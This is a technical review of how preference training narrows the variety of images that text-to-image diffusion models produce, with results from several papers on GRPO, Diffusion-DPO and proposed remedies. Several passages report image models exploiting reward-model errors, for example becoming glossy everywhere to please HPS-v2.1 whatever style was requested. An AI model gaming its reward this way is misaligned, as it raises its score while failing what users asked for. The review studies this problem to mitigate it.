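A wide gap on a single score doesn't guarantee that the preferred image is better in every respect. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a filter that uses several scores to keep pairs whose winner does better in various ways. These pairs are used to train a reward model that can judge noisy, half-finished images. If an image won on fine detail but matched the prompt less well than its rival, heavy noise hides the detail and the loser may become the better image. Such cases are frequent in Pick-a-Pic, according to the paper. The same pairs could mislead Diffusion-DPO, which also trains on noisy images.

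Another approach is to make pairs that differ in a chosen way. Chen and colleagues used a program to repaint parts of real photographs and discarded the cases where the repainting made no visible difference. Like FiFA, this removes pairs a model would learn little from. Repainting only part of a photograph also keeps the rest the same, whereas two images with a wide PickScore gap may differ in many other ways.

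The best number of training examples may be different again for methods that learn from good images alone. Wu and colleagues trained v1.5 on image sets of several sizes, all chosen by HPSv2, and the CLIP score kept rising as they added more images. The 500 they settled on may therefore have been too few for prompt alignment.

Selection also can't improve the images in the dataset. In slides presenting FiFA, Yang, Kim and colleagues call the existing collections outdated and ask for higher-quality preferred images from newer models. They also suggest ordering the training by the size of the gap, so that a model might train on the clear cases first and the close ones later.

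## How preference training narrows the range of images

A preference score rates one image at a time, so it can rise while a model's images for the same prompt become more alike. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 measured this loss of variety. In one, reinforcement learning cut the average distance between images for the same prompt by almost half. Variety can shrink even with perfect labels, because training for a high average reward favours what most people prefer over what a minority prefers.

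### Why correct labels reduce variety

D3PO's formula for the best policy at a single denoising step has a counterpart for whole images. When training weighs reward against a KL penalty, the best policy for a given prompt is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is an image, r(x) its reward, and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each image keeps its original probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β).

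Suppose the reference model draws a prompt in two styles equally often, and the first style has a reward that is higher by 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73 people in 100 prefer it. The best policy then produces the styles in these proportions:

| β | Preferred style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

When β is 1, the model draws each style about as often as people would choose it. When β is 0.1, it almost never draws the style that 27 in 100 people prefer, even though no label was wrong and neither style is faulty.

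Two styles with equal rewards would keep their original proportions at any β, but at a low β even a tiny difference in reward matters, as in the D3PO example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that, under this formula, all the probability moves to the single image with the highest reward as β approaches zero.

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty may protect variety less than expected because training calculates it only on images the model is currently making. Once the model stops making a certain kind of image, that kind drops out of the calculation, and nothing in the penalty pushes the model to bring it back.

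### Overfitting and reward-model errors

The formula describes how training concentrates the model's output on images that raters prefer. Variety can also fall because the model overfits to a few prompts and images, or because it exploits errors in a reward model.

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, isolated overfitting in a toy experiment with no wrong labels and no reward model to exploit. They trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane, grouped into eight clusters, then applied Diffusion-DPO with four clusters labelled good and four labelled bad. The results strayed from the ideal distribution, and long training made the model overfit and lose clusters. Sharpening alone should have kept all four good clusters, since they were equally good.

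Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on reward-model errors in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They studied HPS-v2.1, a published reward model that tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, it gave a high score to an oily, overworked image whose prompt had asked for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowered the image's score. An image model trained against HPS-v2.1 can therefore raise its reward by making every picture glossy, whatever style the user asked for.

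### What a small label set makes worse

The clearest effect of a small label set is more overfitting, because training repeats the same few images and prompts many times. When Lee and colleagues trained on their labelled images alone, FID (higher is worse) nearly doubled, and adding other images reversed much of the increase. After D3PO training on a single prompt, most of the generated hands had the same open pose. HERO, which also trains on one prompt, limits this risk by starting only half of each batch near its best image.

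This evidence is indirect because none of these image studies compared diversity across different numbers of labels. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) comes closer, though it studied language models. It found that the composition of the training data affected when and how sharply a model lost diversity, but not how diverse its outputs finally were. If image models behave the same way, a broader label set would delay the narrowing without preventing it.

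A small number of labels can also exaggerate a preference. If 73% of people prefer one style to another and only three people label the comparison, all three will choose the preferred style 39% of the time. The DPO loss then keeps widening the gap between the styles because no label favors the other one. A single rater with consistent taste has the same effect, though that may be the aim for a personal model.

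A reward model trained on few labels is also likely to make more errors for the image model to exploit. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a related situation on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The program could look up published aesthetic scores for only a limited number of images, and it trained its own reward model on those scores. An existing method, SEIKO, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 with this imperfect reward, but the average distance between its images was only 0.24. Its ImageReward score was −1.69, so the images had also largely stopped matching their prompts.

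Their own method, SQDF, used the same kind of learned reward and a KL penalty, and reached 7.87 with a distance of 0.53. In what appears to be a separate run on the aesthetic score itself, SQDF reached the same 7.87 with a distance of 0.58. The learned reward may have reduced variety somewhat, but the training method made a much larger difference. All the labels in this experiment came from an automatic score, not from people.

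Sharpening itself depends on β and the differences in reward, not on the number of labels, so a larger label set would not remove it.

### Losses measured with reward models

Liu, Li and colleagues used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Flow-GRPO is based on, to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the 45 animal prompts used in D3PO and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on more complex scenes. GRPO makes a group of images for each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The scores came from a reward model, either PickScore or HPSv2.

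To measure variety, they made 40 images for each of 40 prompts and calculated the average distance between images of the same prompt. The distance came from DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. These are the results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Training | v1.5: distance | v1.5: reward | 3.5 Medium: distance | 3.5 Medium: reward |
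|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Ordinary GRPO reduced the distance by 49% on v1.5 and by 42% on 3.5 Medium. The sample images repeat the same breeds, poses and backgrounds. Recall, the share of the original model's images that have a close counterpart among the trained model's images, fell from 100% to 20% on v1.5 and to 7% on 3.5 Medium.

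Chen, Hu and colleagues looked at a different kind of loss, in FLUX.1-dev, a stronger model from 2024. They wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for variety outright, with 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones such as "black and white" or "dimly lit". The training signal was again a reward model, HPS-v2.1. They compared the original with versions trained by two reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and by their own method, D²-Align:

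| Measure | Original | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Similarity between faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Variety of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest preference score and the least variety on every measure. Its coverage of styles fell by three quarters. Three of the four measures use prompts that ask for different things, so a low result on them means the model draws much the same face or style even when the user asks for a different one. The fourth, layout, compares images of the same prompt.

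People also noticed the difference. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of images from five models and chose the model that best delivered the requested variety. On tone, they chose the original model in 26.7% of cases, DanceGRPO in 10.3% and Flow-GRPO in 7.7%. An even split would have given each model 20%.

### A loss with human labels and no reward model

*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from October 2026, tests whether variety also falls when the signal comes directly from people. It tracks two measures of variety in v1.5 during standard Diffusion-DPO training on Pick-a-Pic. One is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, according to LPIPS, a network for judging visual similarity. The other is the variance of features from DINO, a network that responds more to an image's content.

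On both measures, images from standard DPO kept losing variety as training went on, and they fell further behind those from the paper's own method. FID, measured on 50,000 images, also rose during training for standard DPO and several of its variants, on both v1.5 and SDXL.

This result means that a small label set can explain only part of the problem. Over 2,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each, training used each pair about five times, far less often than in the small experiments. There was also no separate reward model to exploit. Sharpening remains a likely cause, as does the weakness described earlier, that the DPO loss can fall even as the model gets worse at the preferred image.

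### Stronger and differently shaped penalties

The simplest remedy is a KL penalty, but it did little to preserve variety in the GRPO tests. With PickScore as the reward, it recovered less than a tenth of the lost distance on both models. The reward fell from 0.59 to 0.55 on v1.5 and hardly changed on 3.5 Medium. The penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have protected more variety, though it would probably have lowered the reward further.

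Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that GRPO-trained models converge on similar faces and camera angles. Their method, described in *DiverseGRPO*, combines a penalty that is stronger in the early stages with a reward for variety. It clusters the images for each prompt by content so it can reward variety across the whole group. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), reports that the method raised the Vendi score by 13% to 18% at the same image quality.

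The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. A set split evenly between two completely different styles would score 2, and one split 88 to 12 would score about 1.4. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, DiverseGRPO raised this score by 12% to 19% over ordinary GRPO in three of four combinations of model and reward, and lowered it by 7% in the fourth.

The October 2026 paper changes the shape of the penalty. Diffusion-DPO treats all errors in the predicted noise alike, whereas this method, APO, measures an error δ as

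|δ|² + λ|Jᵀδ|²

J describes how the reference model's prediction responds to small changes in the noisy image. The second term adds weight in the directions where that prediction changes fastest. The idea is that a step in those directions tends to make a picture unnatural, while a step in other directions may change only a pose or background. The method is ordinary Diffusion-DPO when λ is zero.

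APO did not lower preference scores. On HPSv2 prompts, v1.5 trained with APO reached a PickScore of 22.01 and an ImageReward score of 0.69, compared with 21.55 and 0.34 for Diffusion-DPO. Its FID fell from about 20 to 16.65 during training. APO also took about half the training time because it converged in fewer updates. Increasing β from 500 to 1,500 lowered ImageReward only to 0.64 and left PickScore unchanged, but the paper doesn't report how much variety the stronger setting preserved.

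### Changing the reward

D²-Align corrects the reward instead of penalising drift. The reward, HPS-v2.1, compares the positions of image and prompt in a numerical space, as the CLIP score does. D²-Align first keeps the image model frozen and learns a direction in which to shift every prompt's position. It then trains the image model on the corrected reward. The shift is chosen to raise the scores of the original model's images, so the corrected reward probably also discourages the image model from moving far from its original look.

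With the correction, D²-Align's gain in HPS-v2.1 score was 42% smaller than Flow-GRPO's. Much of Flow-GRPO's extra gain may not have been worth having, since D²-Align scored better on PickScore and ImageReward, which it hadn't trained on. When 20 people compared images from five models on 100 ordinary prompts, they preferred D²-Align's image overall 48.2% of the time.

D²-Align, however, trained the image model for only 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300. A third method, SRPO, also trained for 20 steps and kept most of the original model's variety, so short training could explain part of the result. But Chen, Hu and colleagues also added their correction to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings, and report that this reduced DanceGRPO's narrowing too.

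Adding the CLIP score as a second reward alongside HPS-v2.1 also raised Flow-GRPO's coverage of styles from 0.044 to 0.133 and its variety of tones from 0.168 to 0.316. Flow-GRPO's HPS-v2.1 score fell to 0.343, the same as D²-Align's, but its images were still less varied than D²-Align's on all four measures.

DRIFT, a method by Liu, Li and colleagues, directly rewards variety by giving a bonus to images that differ from the rest of their group. It also adds noise to the numerical form of the prompt and trains on the eight most similar images out of sixteen to exclude outliers. In the GRPO tests, it had the highest reward and the greatest distance between images. A bonus that was too large slowed the rise in reward, and generating the extra images increased training time by 28%.

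DRIFT's bonus and the main measure of variety both used DreamSim, so DRIFT had an advantage on that measure. On v1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT's DreamSim distance was 37% higher than with GRPO and a KL penalty, but its Vendi score was only 3% higher and its recall was almost the same. DRIFT's images differ more from each other, but they recover little of what the original model could make.

### Stopping early

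A model that trains for less time moves less far from its original and so keeps more of its variety, but it also learns less from the labels. Jiang and colleagues looked for a way around this, using the human labels of Pick-a-Pic. They trained a model only lightly with Diffusion-DPO, at about a twentieth of the usual learning rate, and exaggerated the effect when making images:

prediction = reference + w × (trained − reference)

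A w of 1 gives the trained model's own prediction, and a higher w amplifies what the model learned. Preference scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell, though they fell less in models trained for fewer steps. Images also became less natural at high values of w.

Averaged over six automatic scores and two prompt sets, the method beat the original SDXL in 70.3% of comparisons, compared with 65.2% for standard Diffusion-DPO. On v1.5 the two methods were nearly equal, at 63.7% and 63.8%. Jiang and colleagues also plot variety and FID against reward, and report that their method did better than standard training on both. The method doubles the time per image because both models have to run at every denoising step, but a second round of training can combine them into one model.

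### When a loss of variety is welcome

Preference training is meant to narrow the range of images in some ways, such as by producing fewer deformed hands. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* likewise treats some losses of variety in language models as more acceptable than others. It reports the largest loss of variety in meaning when models summarised texts, but describes this loss as acceptable because the summaries were much better. It presents lost variety as a greater concern in creative writing and on questions where people's values differ.

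Average distance also falls when a model makes fewer faulty images. Suppose half of a model's images are good and half are faulty. Two good images are 0.4 apart on average, and any pair that includes a faulty image is 0.8 apart, so the overall average is 0.7. If training raises the share of good images to 90% and leaves them as varied as before, the average falls by about a third, to 0.48, and users lose nothing they would miss. A good deal of the 42% and 49% drops under GRPO could therefore come from making fewer faulty images.

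A better method would be to have people mark the faulty images, then measure the distance between only the good ones before and after training. In this example that distance would stay at 0.4, but it would fall if the good images had all taken on the same pose. Researchers could restrict recall in the same way, by counting how many of the original model's good images still have a close counterpart after training. The people marking images would need to judge only faults and prompt alignment. If they judged overall appeal, they would also remove less popular styles, and the measure would not detect the loss of those styles.

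Another test is whether the model can still produce varied images when prompts ask for them. A model that can't produce a black-and-white picture on request has lost something a user wanted. By this test, much of the narrowing in FLUX.1-dev was unwelcome. Training the model against HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO also lowered its GenEval score from 66% to 52%, so it became less accurate as well as less varied.
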